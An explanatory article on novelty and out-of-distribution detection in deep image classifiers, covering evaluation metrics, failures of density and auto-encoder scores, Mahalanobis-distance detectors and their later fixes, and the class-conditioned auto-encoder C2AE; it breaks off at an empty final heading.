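# Classification-based and contrastive novelty detection in deep networks, and the kinds of distribution shift each one handles

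## What novelty detection is and how it is measured

An image classifier is a neural network that sorts pictures into a fixed list of classes. CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs, has ten classes, including airplane, bird and truck. A network trained on it assigns one of those ten classes to every picture, even a photograph of an apple, because it has no "none of these" output. It can also assign the wrong class with high confidence. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, and the predicted digit had an average probability of 91%.

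Novelty detection is the task of deciding whether a new input comes from the same distribution as the training data, which makes it in-distribution (ID), or from any other distribution, which makes it out-of-distribution (OOD). Developers usually have only ID data to train with. This makes the problem difficult, because the set of inputs outside the training classes has no boundary and nobody can collect a representative sample of it.

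### Neighbouring fields

Several research communities work on versions of this problem under different names. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) sorts them by the kind of change they detect and by whether the system must also classify. Anomaly detection looks for any departure from a clearly defined normal, such as one product on one assembly line. Novelty detection in the narrow sense looks for new classes, which its users tend to want for further study or training, whereas an anomaly detector's users would suspect a fault. Open-set recognition must reject inputs from unknown classes and classify the rest correctly. OOD detection usually involves the same two tasks and differs largely in how it is tested. Open-set researchers split the classes of a single dataset into known and unknown, while OOD researchers treat one dataset as known and others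 as unknown.

Surveys disagree about whether the training data may contain abnormal examples. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues, 2021) uses "anomaly detection" only when it may, and assumes clean data in every other setting. *Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes anomaly detectors as typically training on normal samples alone. Surveys also define "novelty" differently. *Self-Supervised Anomaly Detection in Computer Vision and Beyond* (2022) calls a zebra an anomaly for a horse detector and a new breed of horse a novelty, but under Yang and colleagues' definition the zebra would be the novelty. In its broad sense, the term covers all these fields because they share the same yes-or-no question.

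Miyai, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection and Beyond in Vision Language Model Era*, found that open-set recognition had merged into OOD detection once researchers began to build on CLIP, a large model that links images with text. They also found that research on methods that train on a single class had declined, partly because scores on the common datasets had reached about 99%.

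### Four kinds of test

**Semantic shift** means that the input shows a class absent from training, like the apple above. Such data can be near the training data or far from it. The shared benchmark OpenOOD, extended in *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), pairs CIFAR-10 with near-OOD photographs of other objects, such as bottles and apples, and with far-OOD images of digits, house numbers, textures and scenes. ImageNet's thousand classes are too varied to rank by meaning, so *OpenOOD v1.5* groups outside datasets for ImageNet as near or far by how difficult they were for existing detectors. Lower scores on the near group therefore follow from how it was chosen and are not an independent finding.

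**Covariate shift** changes an input's appearance but not its class. A common example is a blurry photograph of a dog. Bad weather and changes in drawing style also cause covariate shift.

A **local defect** is a small fault in an otherwise ordinary object, such as a chip in the rim of a bottle. Most of the image matches the training data, so a detector that summarises the whole image can easily miss the defect. Yang and colleagues name MVTec AD, a set of industrial inspection images, as the most popular benchmark.

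An **adversarial input** is one that somebody has altered on purpose to mislead the network, such as a picture of a dog with pixel changes too small to notice that make the network label it a truck. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Jaziri, Rogmann and colleagues, 2026) points out that such an image looks nearly identical to a normal one but produces drastically different activity inside the network. The paper classes adversarial inputs as a covariate shift, as Yang and colleagues do. They still need a separate test because an attacker chooses the change that does the most damage, whereas blur isn't chosen to mislead the network.

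Researchers disagree about whether a novelty detector should flag covariate shift. Zhang and colleagues treat the blurry dog as in-distribution because a good classifier should still label it a dog, and *COOkeD* (2025) follows the same rule. Yang and colleagues accept this as the mainstream view but allow exceptions. For example, a model that reads medical scans or a game-playing system built for one environment may have to reject any input that departs from its training conditions. *Exploring Covariate and Concept Shift for Detection and Calibration of Out-of-Distribution Data* (2021) goes further and argues that confidence should drop under either kind of shift.

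The disagreement affects how one reads a benchmark result. *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) reported that detectors meant to find new classes had mostly been responding to changes in appearance. Such detectors do well on far-OOD data, where class and appearance both change, but badly when the test includes familiar classes in a new style, which they mistake for OOD. A user who wants restyled images flagged would count those detections as correct.

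A detector's output also can't show which kind of change has occurred. Nearly all detectors reduce an image to one score. Jaziri and colleagues showed, for networks trained on CIFAR-10, that the scores for different kinds of out-of-distribution input overlap heavily, even when they are well separated from the scores for in-distribution input. They also proved that, under mild conditions, different input distributions can produce exactly the same distribution of scores. Someone who wants to discard corrupted images but retrain on images of new classes therefore needs information beyond the score.

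### What the training data contain

Three training settings are common, and MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, can illustrate all of them. In the one-class setting, the detector is trained on images of a single digit and must flag the other nine. In the second setting, it is trained on unlabeled images of several digits, such as 0 to 5, and must flag the remaining four. The third setting uses the same images as the second, but with labels.

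When the training data have class labels, a developer can train an ordinary classifier and compute a novelty score from its output. Unlabeled data provide no obvious training task, so much of the work on novelty detection consists of inventing one. Unlabeled data from many classes can be harder to handle than data from one class, because they form separate clusters and the detector has to treat inputs that fall between the clusters as novel.

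### From an image to a score

A classifier works in two stages. The encoder turns the image into a vector, a list of perhaps several hundred numbers, and these numbers are the image's features. A last layer then turns the features into one number per class, the logit. Logits can take any value, so a function named softmax converts them into positive numbers that add up to one:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

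Here zᵢ is the logit for class i and pᵢ is the resulting probability. Logits of 4, 1 and 0 for three classes give probabilities of about 0.94, 0.05 and 0.02. The exponential magnifies differences between logits, so raising the first logit from 4 to 6 increases its class's probability to more than 0.99. Hendrycks and Gimpel attribute much of the overconfidence of classifiers to this effect, since a modest change in the logits can make an uncertain answer look nearly certain. The probabilities must also add up to one over the known classes, so the classifier can't assign any probability to an input belonging to none of them.

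Training adjusts the network to reduce a loss, which measures how wrong its answers are. Classifiers normally use the cross-entropy loss. For a single image, this is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct class. In the example with logits 4, 1 and 0, the loss is 0.07 if the first class is correct and 4.07 if the third is. The loss is summed over training images only, so it does not reward the network for being unsure about an apple.

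A detection score is a number computed for each input, which the detector compares with a threshold. The oldest score still in wide use is the maximum softmax probability (MSP), which Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed as a baseline. The detector takes the largest softmax probability and labels the input OOD if that probability is below the threshold. This requires nothing beyond the classifier itself. It works to some extent because familiar images tend to receive higher probabilities than unfamiliar ones, even when both are high. The noise that the digit classifier labeled with 91% confidence was still fairly easy to separate from real digits, because most of the digits scored higher.

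### AUROC and FPR95

The best threshold depends on how harmful missed novelties and false alarms are, which a benchmark cannot determine. Researchers therefore mostly report the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This curve plots the share of ID inputs accepted against the share of OOD inputs wrongly accepted as the threshold moves. The area is the probability that a randomly chosen ID input gets a more ID-like score than a randomly chosen OOD input.

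Suppose three ID images score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and two OOD images score 0.6 and 0.3, with higher meaning more familiar. There are six ways to pair an ID image with an OOD image. The ID images at 0.9 and 0.8 score higher than both OOD images, which makes four correctly ordered pairs. The ID image at 0.4 scores higher than the OOD image at 0.3 but lower than the one at 0.6, which adds a fifth. The AUROC is the fraction of pairs in the right order, so here it is five out of six, or 83%. A detector that scored at random would get 50% on average, and a perfect one would get 100%.

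A second common metric, FPR95, is the share of OOD inputs that the detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of ID inputs. Lower values are better. With only three ID images, accepting 95% means accepting all three, so the threshold can be no higher than 0.4. At 0.4, the detector accepts the OOD image that scores 0.6 and rejects the one that scores 0.3, so FPR95 is 50%.

The two measures can give quite different impressions of the same detector. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (Liang, Li and Srikant, 2017) tested MSP on a CIFAR-10 classifier, using crops from Tiny ImageNet as the OOD images. The AUROC was 95.3%, which is close to perfect, but FPR95 was 34.7%, so the detector accepted more than a third of the OOD images as familiar. False alarms can also outnumber correct detections when novel inputs are rare. If 10 inputs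 in 1,000 were novel, this detector at the FPR95 threshold would catch six or seven of them and raise about 50 false alarms on ordinary images. AUROC does not reflect this because it does not change with the proportion of novel inputs.

Papers also differ in which inputs they count as "positive". Liang and colleagues and *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) use ID inputs, while Zhang and colleagues use OOD inputs. AUROC is the same either way, but when OOD inputs are positive, FPR95 is the share of familiar inputs flagged as novel when the detector catches 95% of the novel ones. For the five toy images, this gives one in three, compared with one in two when ID inputs are positive. Comparing FPR95 across papers therefore means little unless they use the same convention.

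### Why density and reconstruction scores disappointed

One older method, which needs no class labels, is to train a model of the probability density of the training images and flag any image to which it assigns low probability. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, tested this with Glow, a network that computes an exact likelihood for any image. They trained it on CIFAR-10 and measured bits per dimension, where a lower figure means a more probable image. Unseen CIFAR-10 photographs averaged 3.464. Photographs of house numbers, which share no class with CIFAR-10, averaged 2.389, so the model assigned them far higher probability than new images from the dataset it was trained on. Two other families of density model behaved the same way. A Glow trained on house numbers, however, did not assign higher probability to CIFAR-10. For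 a simplified version of Glow, Nalisnick and colleagues could explain the gap by the mean and variance of the pixel data and the curvature of the model, none of which has much to do with what the picture shows.

The other approach uses an auto-encoder, a network that compresses an image into a short code and rebuilds the image from it. The novelty score is the reconstruction error, on the assumption that a network trained on familiar images will rebuild unfamiliar ones badly. This assumption can fail. Suppose all training points lie on the line where both coordinates are equal, and the code is a single number. A linear auto-encoder learns to store the position along the line, so it rebuilds the point (1000, 1000) without error even if no training point had a coordinate above 5.

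Bouman and Heskes (2025), in *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable*, proved that linear auto-encoders can reconstruct inputs far from the training data with low error. They then trained a convolutional auto-encoder with a two-dimensional code on the digits 4, 5 and 7, searched the space of codes, and decoded a point far from the training data. The resulting image resembled none of the three digits, yet its reconstruction error was 0.014, while the lowest error for any normal digit was 8.47. The fault appeared only in some runs, depending on the choice of digits and the random starting weights. A developer who has only normal data cannot tell whether their own model has it.

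An auto-encoder can rebuild unfamiliar images well even when they are real rather than made up. *When Does Unsupervised Learning Succeed or Fail?* (Yamaç, Mustu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a handwritten 1, which can lie close to the range of images that a model of 4, 5 and 7 can produce, so that the model rebuilds it well. Training reduces the error on the training images but does not limit what else the network can rebuild. Shrinking the network is not a safe fix, because a network with too little capacity keeps what the classes have in common, drops what is particular to each, and begins to fail on familiar images. *Wasserstein normalized autoencoder for anomaly detection* (2025) concludes that an auto-encoder should learn the distribution of its training data, so that error rises wherever such data are scarce, and that minimising the error alone does not achieve this.

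Classification-based methods replace both scores with a classification task. If the training images have class labels, the task can be to predict each image's class. This fails when there is only one class, because the network can reach zero loss by labeling everything "normal". Salehi and colleagues describe a related collapse in Deep SVDD, which trains a network to gather its features around one point. After enough training, the network maps every input to that point, whether or not the input is normal. One way to avoid collapse is to create labels. The developer rotates each training image by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees and trains the network to predict the rotation, which it cannot do by giving the same answer every time. An image is then suspect if the network cannot predict its rotation with confidence. Contrastive training avoids collapse with a loss that pulls the features of related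 inputs together and pushes those of other inputs apart, so mapping every input to one point produces a high loss.

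## Measuring distance in a classifier's features: one detector for unfamiliar and adversarial inputs

Softmax probabilities must add up to one over the known classes, even when an input lies far from all of them. In *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018) used distance to build a detector that works with any trained classifier and leaves its weights unchanged. They meant it to detect both out-of-distribution and adversarial inputs, which earlier researchers had mostly studied separately.

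### One Gaussian per class

The developer runs every training image through the classifier and records its features f(x) from the layer just before the logits. Averaging the features of the Nₖ images in class k gives the class mean:

μₖ = (1/Nₖ) Σᵢ f(xᵢ), summed over the images of class k

All classes share one covariance matrix, which describes how widely the features spread around their class means in each direction:

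S = (1/N) Σₖ Σᵢ (f(xᵢ) − μₖ)(f(xᵢ) − μₖ)ᵀ, where N is the total number of training images and i runs over the images of class k

These numbers define one Gaussian, or bell-shaped, distribution per class. The Gaussians have different centres but the same shape. For a new input, the squared Mahalanobis distance to class k is

dₖ(x) = (f(x) − μₖ)ᵀ S⁻¹ (f(x) − μₖ)

This is the ordinary squared distance after rescaling each direction by the spread of the training features. A gap of one unit counts for a lot in a direction where those features hardly vary, and for little where they vary widely. The detection score is minus the distance to the nearest class, so higher values mean more familiar:

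M(x) = −minₖ dₖ(x)

### The link with softmax

To justify the Gaussians, Lee and colleagues pointed to Gaussian discriminant analysis, a classical way to classify data by modelling each class as a Gaussian. Suppose the classes really are Gaussian with a shared covariance, and a share πₖ of all inputs belongs to class k. The density of class k at f(x) is then proportional to exp(−dₖ(x)/2). Writing f for f(x) and multiplying out the distance gives three terms:

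−½ dₖ = −½ fᵀS⁻¹f + μₖᵀS⁻¹f − ½ μₖᵀS⁻¹μₖ

The first term is the same for every class. Bayes' rule divides each class's density by the total over all classes, so that term cancels, which leaves

P(k | x) = exp(wₖᵀf + bₖ) / Σⱼ exp(wⱼᵀf + bⱼ), with wₖ = S⁻¹μₖ and bₖ = −½ μₖᵀS⁻¹μₖ + log πₖ

This is a softmax classifier with weights wₖ and biases bₖ. The term that cancelled from the softmax probabilities measures how large the features are relative to their usual spread, and the Mahalanobis distance includes it.

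Gaussian classes with a shared covariance lead to a softmax classifier, but the converse doesn't hold, because a softmax classifier can also work well on features that aren't Gaussian. Lee and colleagues therefore claimed only that the features might be distributed this way. As evidence, they assigned test images to the class with the nearest mean, by Mahalanobis distance, and got about the same accuracy as the softmax layer.

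A small example shows how sharply the two scores can conflict. Suppose there are two features and two equally common classes with means (−2, 0) and (2, 0). The variance is 1 along the first coordinate and 0.01 along the second, so S = diag(1, 0.01). For an input at (2, 1), the two logits differ by 8 and the softmax confidence is 0.9997, so MSP would accept it. But the input is one unit from the nearest mean along the second coordinate, where the standard deviation is 0.1, so its squared Mahalanobis distance is 1²/0.01 = 100.

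An input at (4, 0) is two units from the nearest mean, which is farther than the first input in ordinary (Euclidean) distance, but its squared Mahalanobis distance is only 2²/1 = 4. About 14% of the class's members would lie at least that far from the mean, while practically none would reach 100.

### Nudging the input and combining layers

Lee and colleagues added two steps to the plain distance. They adapted the first from ODIN, a detector that Liang and colleagues had proposed in 2017 as an improvement on MSP. ODIN divides the logits by a number T, called the temperature, before applying softmax:

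pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

With logits of 4, 1 and 0, a temperature of 1,000 lowers the top probability from 0.94 to 0.3341. Raising the first logit to 6 increases it to 0.3346. The top probabilities no longer cluster near 1, and the score rises almost linearly with the top logit's lead over the average logit. ODIN also changes each pixel by a small amount ε, in the direction that raises the top probability, and computes the score from the altered image.

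The Mahalanobis detector uses the same kind of nudge but aims it at its own score:

x̂ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓM(x))

The gradient ∇ₓM(x) gives the effect of each pixel on the score, and the sign function keeps only whether that effect is positive or negative. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), a simple adversarial attack, does the same calculation with the classifier's loss in place of the score. The detector applies this step to every input, so it helps only if it raises the scores of familiar images more than those of unfamiliar ones.

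The second addition brings in earlier layers of the network. Lee and colleagues computed the score at different depths of a DenseNet, a common image network, trained on CIFAR-10. Earlier layers often gave better detection than the last one, for example on Tiny ImageNet and on LSUN, a collection of photographs of scenes. The full method therefore repeats the whole procedure at several layers. Each has its own class means, covariance matrix and nudge, and produces its own score Mₗ(x). The final score is a weighted sum:

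Σₗ aₗMₗ(x)

Logistic regression, a simple two-class classifier, chooses the weights aₗ from examples labeled normal or abnormal. It can give a useless layer a weight near zero, but unlike the plain distance, it needs examples of abnormal inputs.

### The results reported in 2018

Lee and colleagues measured how much each step contributed using a 34-layer ResNet, another common image network, trained on CIFAR-10. They used SVHN, the dataset of house-number photographs, as the OOD data. The middle column below gives the true negative rate at 95% true positives, which is 100% minus FPR95.

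| Score | OOD images rejected | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 32.5% | 89.9% |
| ODIN | 86.6% | 96.7% |
| Mahalanobis, last layer only | 54.5% | 93.9% |
| with the nudge | 92.3% | 98.3% |
| with several layers | 91.5% | 98.4% |
| with both | 96.4% | 99.1% |

The plain distance beat MSP but was far behind ODIN. With either addition, it overtook ODIN. The researchers chose the size of the nudge and the layer weights using 1,000 images from CIFAR-10 and 1,000 from SVHN, which also supplied the OOD test images. They tuned ODIN the same way, so only the figures for MSP and the plain distance come from detectors developed without OOD data.

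The adversarial inputs came from FGSM and three stronger attacks. The basic iterative method (BIM) repeats FGSM in smaller steps. DeepFool looks for the closest image that the classifier labels differently, and the Carlini-Wagner attack (CW) searches for the smallest change that misleads the classifier. FGSM reduced the ResNet's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 93.7% to 24.0%, and the other three each reduced it to below 1%.

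The researchers used a tenth of the test images to fit the detector. Besides normal and attacked images, the fitting data included images with random noise. They first tuned the detector on the attack it would face, then tuned it on FGSM alone and tested it on the others. For comparison, they tuned an earlier detector, based on local intrinsic dimensionality (LID), on FGSM as well. LID is computed from the distances between an input and its nearest neighbours. The AUROCs for the CIFAR-10 ResNet were:

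| Attack | Mahalanobis, tuned on the same attack | Mahalanobis, tuned on FGSM | LID, tuned on FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 99.9% | 99.9% | 99.7% |
| BIM | 99.6% | 98.9% | 95.4% |
| DeepFool | 91.6% | 78.1% | 71.9% |
| CW | 95.8% | 93.9% | 77.5% |

Tuning the detector on FGSM worked well for BIM and CW but poorly for DeepFool. For a ResNet trained on SVHN, the detector's score on DeepFool fell from 95.7% to 72.2%. All four attacks targeted only the classifier, but an attacker who knows about the detector can try to fool both.

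The stored class means also let a developer add a new class without retraining the network. Once someone has collected and labeled examples of the class, the developer computes their mean and updates the shared covariance. Lee and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-100, which resembles CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes. They trained on half the classes and added the rest one at a time. On a combined measure of accuracy on old and new classes, this method reached 40.0%, compared with 32.7% for a softmax layer that they retrained as each class arrived.

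### One formula but several detectors

The same formula handles OOD and adversarial inputs, but with different settings. In their main results, Lee and colleagues tuned the nudge and layer weights separately for each pair of ID and OOD datasets and for each attack, so their work was more a method for building detectors than a single detector for every abnormal input.

They also tested tuning without OOD examples, using only ID images and FGSM-altered versions of them. The share of images rejected by the CIFAR-100 ResNet fell from 90.9% to 56.6% for LSUN and from 91.9% to 41.9% for SVHN. Three other combinations of network and datasets lost about 20 points each, and the remaining 13 changed by less than five points. For the CIFAR-10 ResNet, the share fell from 96.4% to 75.8% on SVHN but only from 98.9% to 98.1% on LSUN. A developer without OOD data could not tell which case applied.

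Even at 56.6%, the detector did much better on LSUN than MSP (18.8%) or ODIN tuned on the same FGSM images (31.6%). Lee and colleagues also wrote that their method tuned without OOD data outperformed ODIN tuned with it. Their figures support this for 15 of 18 combinations of network and datasets. The three exceptions all used SVHN as the OOD data. In the worst of them, the CIFAR-100 ResNet, ODIN tuned on SVHN rejected 62.7% of the SVHN images, while the Mahalanobis detector rejected only 41.9%.

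Tuning on the wrong kind of OOD data can even make the detector worse than chance. In *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?*, Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020) tuned the full detector for the CIFAR-100 ResNet on SVHN and tested it on LSUN. Its AUROC was 43.4%, compared with 98.2% when it was tuned on LSUN. A detector tuned on LSUN still reached 92.5% on SVHN. Such failures probably happen because different layers are useful for different inputs, so weights that suit one kind of OOD data can work poorly on another.

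### Where the signal comes from

Kamoi and Kobayashi doubted the original explanation for the detector's success because its main assumption, that all classes have the same covariance, is implausible. A softmax classifier separates classes mainly by the direction of the feature vector, so each class tends to spread outward from the origin along its own direction. Classes stretched along different directions can't all have the same covariance.

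The distance can be rewritten as a sum over the principal components of the features, which are perpendicular directions ordered by how much the training data vary along them:

d(x) = Σᵢ yᵢ²/λᵢ

Here yᵢ is the input's offset from the mean along component i, and λᵢ is the variance of the training features along that component. Dividing by λᵢ makes the distance very sensitive to small offsets along components with little variance. The second coordinate in the worked example had little variance. It carried no information about the class, but it was the only reason for rejecting the input at (2, 1).

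The CIFAR-10 ResNet produces 512 features. Kamoi and Kobayashi found that a simple classifier using only the first nine components was 94.1% accurate, the same as with all 512. With only components 10 to 512, it was 20.5% accurate, when guessing would give 10%. The later components were more useful for detecting SVHN images. The plain distance had an AUROC of 94.1% on components 10 to 512, 88.1% on the first nine, and 93.9% on all 512.

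They then discarded the class labels and fitted one Gaussian to all the training features. This "marginal" version also reached 93.9%. So on this test, the Mahalanobis score mostly picked up unusual activity in directions that the classifier hardly uses, and did not measure the classifier's confidence, although the softmax derivation had suggested it would.

ODIN does rely on the classifier's confidence, so Kamoi and Kobayashi expected the two methods to complement each other. They added the ODIN score as another input to the logistic regression, which they tuned on SVHN and tested on LSUN. The AUROC rose from 86.1% to 98.4% for the CIFAR-10 ResNet but only from 43.4% to 51.9% for the CIFAR-100 ResNet, so the combination did not solve the tuning problem. It also made the detector more fragile against new adversarial attacks.

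### Relative distance for near OOD

House numbers differ from CIFAR photographs in almost every respect. In *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021) tested a harder case, with CIFAR-100 as ID data and CIFAR-10 as near OOD. The plain distance had an AUROC of 74.9%, below MSP's 80.1%. The marginal version, which was very effective on house numbers, scored only 52.9%.

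When Ren and colleagues split the distance into components, they found the reverse of the SVHN pattern. CIFAR-10 images stood out from CIFAR-100 images along the 120 components with the most variance but looked much like them along the rest. Each of the remaining components still added to the total distance, and together they masked the difference in the first 120.

Their remedy, the relative Mahalanobis distance, subtracts a second distance from the first:

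RMDₖ(x) = dₖ(x) − d₀(x)

Here d₀ is the distance to a single Gaussian fitted to all the training features without class labels. Along a direction that carries no class information, the class Gaussians and the single Gaussian are nearly identical, so that direction's contributions to the two distances cancel. The detector takes the smallest RMDₖ over the classes and flags the input if that value is too high.

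Ren and colleagues illustrated the effect with simulated 1,024-dimensional data in which only the first dimension distinguished the classes. The familiar classes were centred at −1 and 1 in that dimension, and the novel ones at −3 and 3. The plain distance separated familiar from novel inputs with an AUROC of 83.1%, while the relative distance separated them perfectly.

The gains on real data varied. On CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10, the AUROC rose to 81.0%, less than one point above MSP. The largest gain without pretraining was on bacterial DNA sequences, with ten familiar classes and sixty new ones, where the relative distance scored 69.0% and the plain distance 53.1%. As training continued, the plain distance's AUROC fell from 66.2% to 53.1% while the classifier's test accuracy improved. The relative distance's AUROC rose along with accuracy and then levelled off.

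After the researchers fine-tuned a large pretrained network on CIFAR-100, the relative distance did slightly worse than the plain one (93.1% versus 94.4%). They conjectured that fine-tuning had already removed most of the uninformative features.

Subtracting the second distance can also hide novel inputs, as the two-class example shows. A single Gaussian fitted to both classes has mean (0, 0) and covariance diag(5, 0.01). For the input at (2, 1), d₀ is 100.8, so the relative distance is 100 − 100.8 = −0.8. The class mean (2, 0) has the same relative distance, so by this score the input is as familiar as the class mean. The input at (4, 0) gets 4 − 3.2 = 0.8 and now looks more novel than the input at (2, 1). The subtraction removes evidence from directions without class information, which is the evidence Kamoi and Kobayashi had found most useful for detecting house numbers.

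### Removing the length of the features

By 2025, researchers had largely stopped combining layers and applied the Mahalanobis score to the last features alone. This removed the need for OOD examples, but results varied widely between networks. In *Mahalanobis++*, Müller and Hein (2025) traced much of this variation to the length (norm) of the feature vector.

If the features of a class followed a Gaussian distribution in a thousand or so dimensions, the feature vectors would all have nearly the same length. Müller and Hein found that the lengths varied far more than this in SwinV2-B, an accurate ImageNet classifier, both within and between classes. Distance tended to increase with the length of the feature vector, whether or not the image was familiar, so OOD images with short feature vectors passed as familiar.

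In the two-class example, an input at (0, 1) has a squared distance of 104 from either mean. Shrinking its features to a tenth of their length moves it to (0, 0.1) and reduces the squared distance to 5, without changing the features' direction. Images of a single flat colour often produce short features because they contain little variation and cause little activity in the network.

Mahalanobis++ divides every feature vector by its length before fitting the means and covariance, and does the same to each new input:

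f̂(x) = f(x) / ‖f(x)‖

The change keeps only the direction of the vector, requires no retraining and has no settings to tune. On NINCO, an OOD dataset for ImageNet whose makers removed familiar classes, it reduced the FPR95 of SwinV2-B from 58.2% to 31.3%. Across 44 ImageNet models and five OOD datasets, the mean FPR95 fell from 42.5% to 34.9%. MSP averaged 52.7%, and the strongest earlier method not based on Mahalanobis distance averaged 41.9%.

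The normalised score was better for 41 of the 44 models. Two of the exceptions were vision transformers trained with a particular combination of augmentation and regularisation. Their feature lengths were already close to what a Gaussian would produce, so dividing by them had nothing to correct, and FPR95 rose by about three points. The biggest improvement was in a ResNet trained with a contrastive loss that uses class labels, where FPR95 fell from 95.5% to 44.5%.

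Müller and Hein also ran 17 tests with simple synthetic images, such as noise, and counted a test as failed if the detector accepted 10% or more of its images. SwinV2 failed 10 of the tests with the original score and none after normalisation. A transformer based on CLIP went from 14 failures to none.

Combining normalisation with the relative distance gave an average of 38.9% over the five datasets, four points worse than normalisation alone. On NINCO the two were almost level, at 43.2% and 42.9%. It remains unclear whether either repair can provide a single detector for both kinds of input, because Ren and colleagues and Müller and Hein tested them on OOD data and not on attacks.

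All these versions also depend on means and covariances measured on the original training images. In *Tracking the Discriminative Axis*, Lee, Yang and colleagues (2026) applied severe corruptions such as noise and blur to both the ID and OOD images in ImageNet tests. The Mahalanobis score and other detectors that rely on stored training statistics fell to an AUROC of about 50%.

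## Reconstructing an image under each class label: the class-conditioned auto-encoder

A plain auto-encoder can reconstruct unfamiliar images well because it is never trained to reconstruct anything badly. *C2AE* (Oza and Patel, 2019) uses class labels to add this training. Its class-conditioned auto-encoder takes an image and a label, and learns to return the same image if the label is right and a different one if it is wrong. An image that is reconstructed poorly under every label probably belongs to none of the known classes.

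The method is meant for open-set recognition, so it must classify images from known classes as well as detect images from unknown ones. Most earlier deep-learning methods adjusted the softmax scores to do both. Oza and Patel thought it extremely hard to find one score that did both well, so they separated the tasks. A classifier predicts the class, and the method then accepts or rejects that prediction based on the reconstruction error.

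### Training the classifier and then the decoder

In the first stage, the developer trains an encoder F and a classifier on the k known classes with cross-entropy loss, then freezes both so that later stages can't change the classifier's predictions.

The second stage trains a decoder G to turn the encoder's features z = F(x) back into an image. The label enters as a vector lⱼ with +1 in position j and −1 everywhere else, so the second of three classes has the vector (−1, +1, −1). Two small networks, each a single layer, convert this vector into a list of scales γⱼ and a list of shifts βⱼ, both as long as z. They then alter the features:

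zⱼ = γⱼ ⊙ z + βⱼ

The symbol ⊙ means multiplying each feature by its own scale. Suppose z is (3, 1). If the label "bird" has scales (1, 1) and shifts (0, 0), the decoder receives (3, 1) unchanged. If "truck" has scales (0.2, −1) and shifts (1, 2), the decoder receives (1.6, 1) and will produce a different image.

Each training image xᵢ passes through the decoder under its true label and under a randomly chosen wrong one. This gives two losses:

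L_match = (1/N) Σᵢ ‖xᵢ − G(zᵢ under the true label)‖₁

L_non-match = (1/N) Σᵢ ‖x′ᵢ − G(zᵢ under a wrong label)‖₁

Here N is the number of images in the batch, x′ᵢ is a training image from a different class than xᵢ, and ‖·‖₁ is the sum of the absolute differences between pixels. Training minimises 0.9 L_match + 0.1 L_non-match, so reconstruction error under the true label gets 90% of the weight.

The second loss gives the decoder a definite target. If the loss simply rewarded a large error, the decoder could keep lowering it by producing ever more extreme pixels. But x′ᵢ is chosen at random, and the input doesn't determine which image it will be. The output with the lowest expected loss is therefore the pixel-by-pixel median of the candidates, so a wrong label should tend to produce a blurred mixture rather than a convincing picture of another class.

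Oza and Patel also trained small versions of the network on two-dimensional points. These versions accepted only points close to the training data, whereas a linear auto-encoder can rebuild points far from it. The labels may not be the cause of this difference. The small decoders had a hidden layer of sigmoid units, whose values stay between 0 and 1, so they could not output very distant points under any label.

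### Setting the threshold with extreme value theory

After training, the developer decodes every training image twice, once under its true label and once under a random wrong label, and compares each result with the original. The error under the true label is the match error, and the error under the wrong label is the non-match error. The developer uses match errors as a guide to the errors on known classes, and non-match errors as a substitute for errors on unknown classes, since the developer has no examples of those.

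The threshold should lie where the largest match errors overlap with the smallest non-match errors. Few training images fall in this region, so Oza and Patel fitted a smooth curve to the tail of each error distribution. An earlier open-set method that Patel helped develop did much the same with sparse representation, which rebuilds an image from a few training images. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) describes how this turns open-set recognition into two hypothesis tests, one for each kind of error.

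The curve comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with unusually large or small values. For many distributions, the amount w by which a value exceeds a high cut-off u approximately follows the generalised Pareto distribution. The probability that the excess is at most w is

G(w) = 1 − (1 + ζw/μ)^(−1/ζ) if ζ ≠ 0

G(w) = 1 − exp(−w/μ) if ζ = 0

The scale μ sets how far the tail extends, and the shape ζ how slowly it decays. To choose u, the developer examines the average excess over each candidate cut-off, which changes linearly with u when the generalised Pareto distribution fits. The developer then estimates μ and ζ by maximum likelihood. The theory applies only to large values, so the developer reverses the sign of the non-match errors before fitting their lower tail.

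The best threshold τ minimises the total probability of a mistake:

(1 − pᵤ) × P(the detector rejects a known image) + pᵤ × P(the detector accepts an unknown image)

Here pᵤ is the share of inputs that the developer expects to come from unknown classes. Suppose 10% of match errors exceed 10, 10% of non-match errors are below 20, and both tails are exponential with μ = 2. For a threshold τ between 10 and 20, the probability that a match error exceeds τ is 0.1 exp(−(τ − 10)/2), and the probability that a non-match error is below τ is 0.1 exp(−(20 − τ)/2). If half of all inputs are unknown, the best threshold is 15, and the detector misclassifies 0.8% of known images and 0.8% of unknown ones. If only 6.7% are unknown, the best threshold rises to 17.6, and the detector rejects 0.2% of known images and accepts 3.1% of unknown ones.

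The accuracy of this calculation depends on how well the non-match errors represent the errors on unknown images. Oza and Patel compared histograms for SVHN and found that the match and non-match errors from training closely resembled the errors on known and unknown test images, respectively. However, each non-match error comes from one wrong label, while the test uses the smallest error over all k labels, which will tend to be lower. With many classes, the detector could therefore accept more unknown images than the fitted curve predicts.

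### Testing an image under every label

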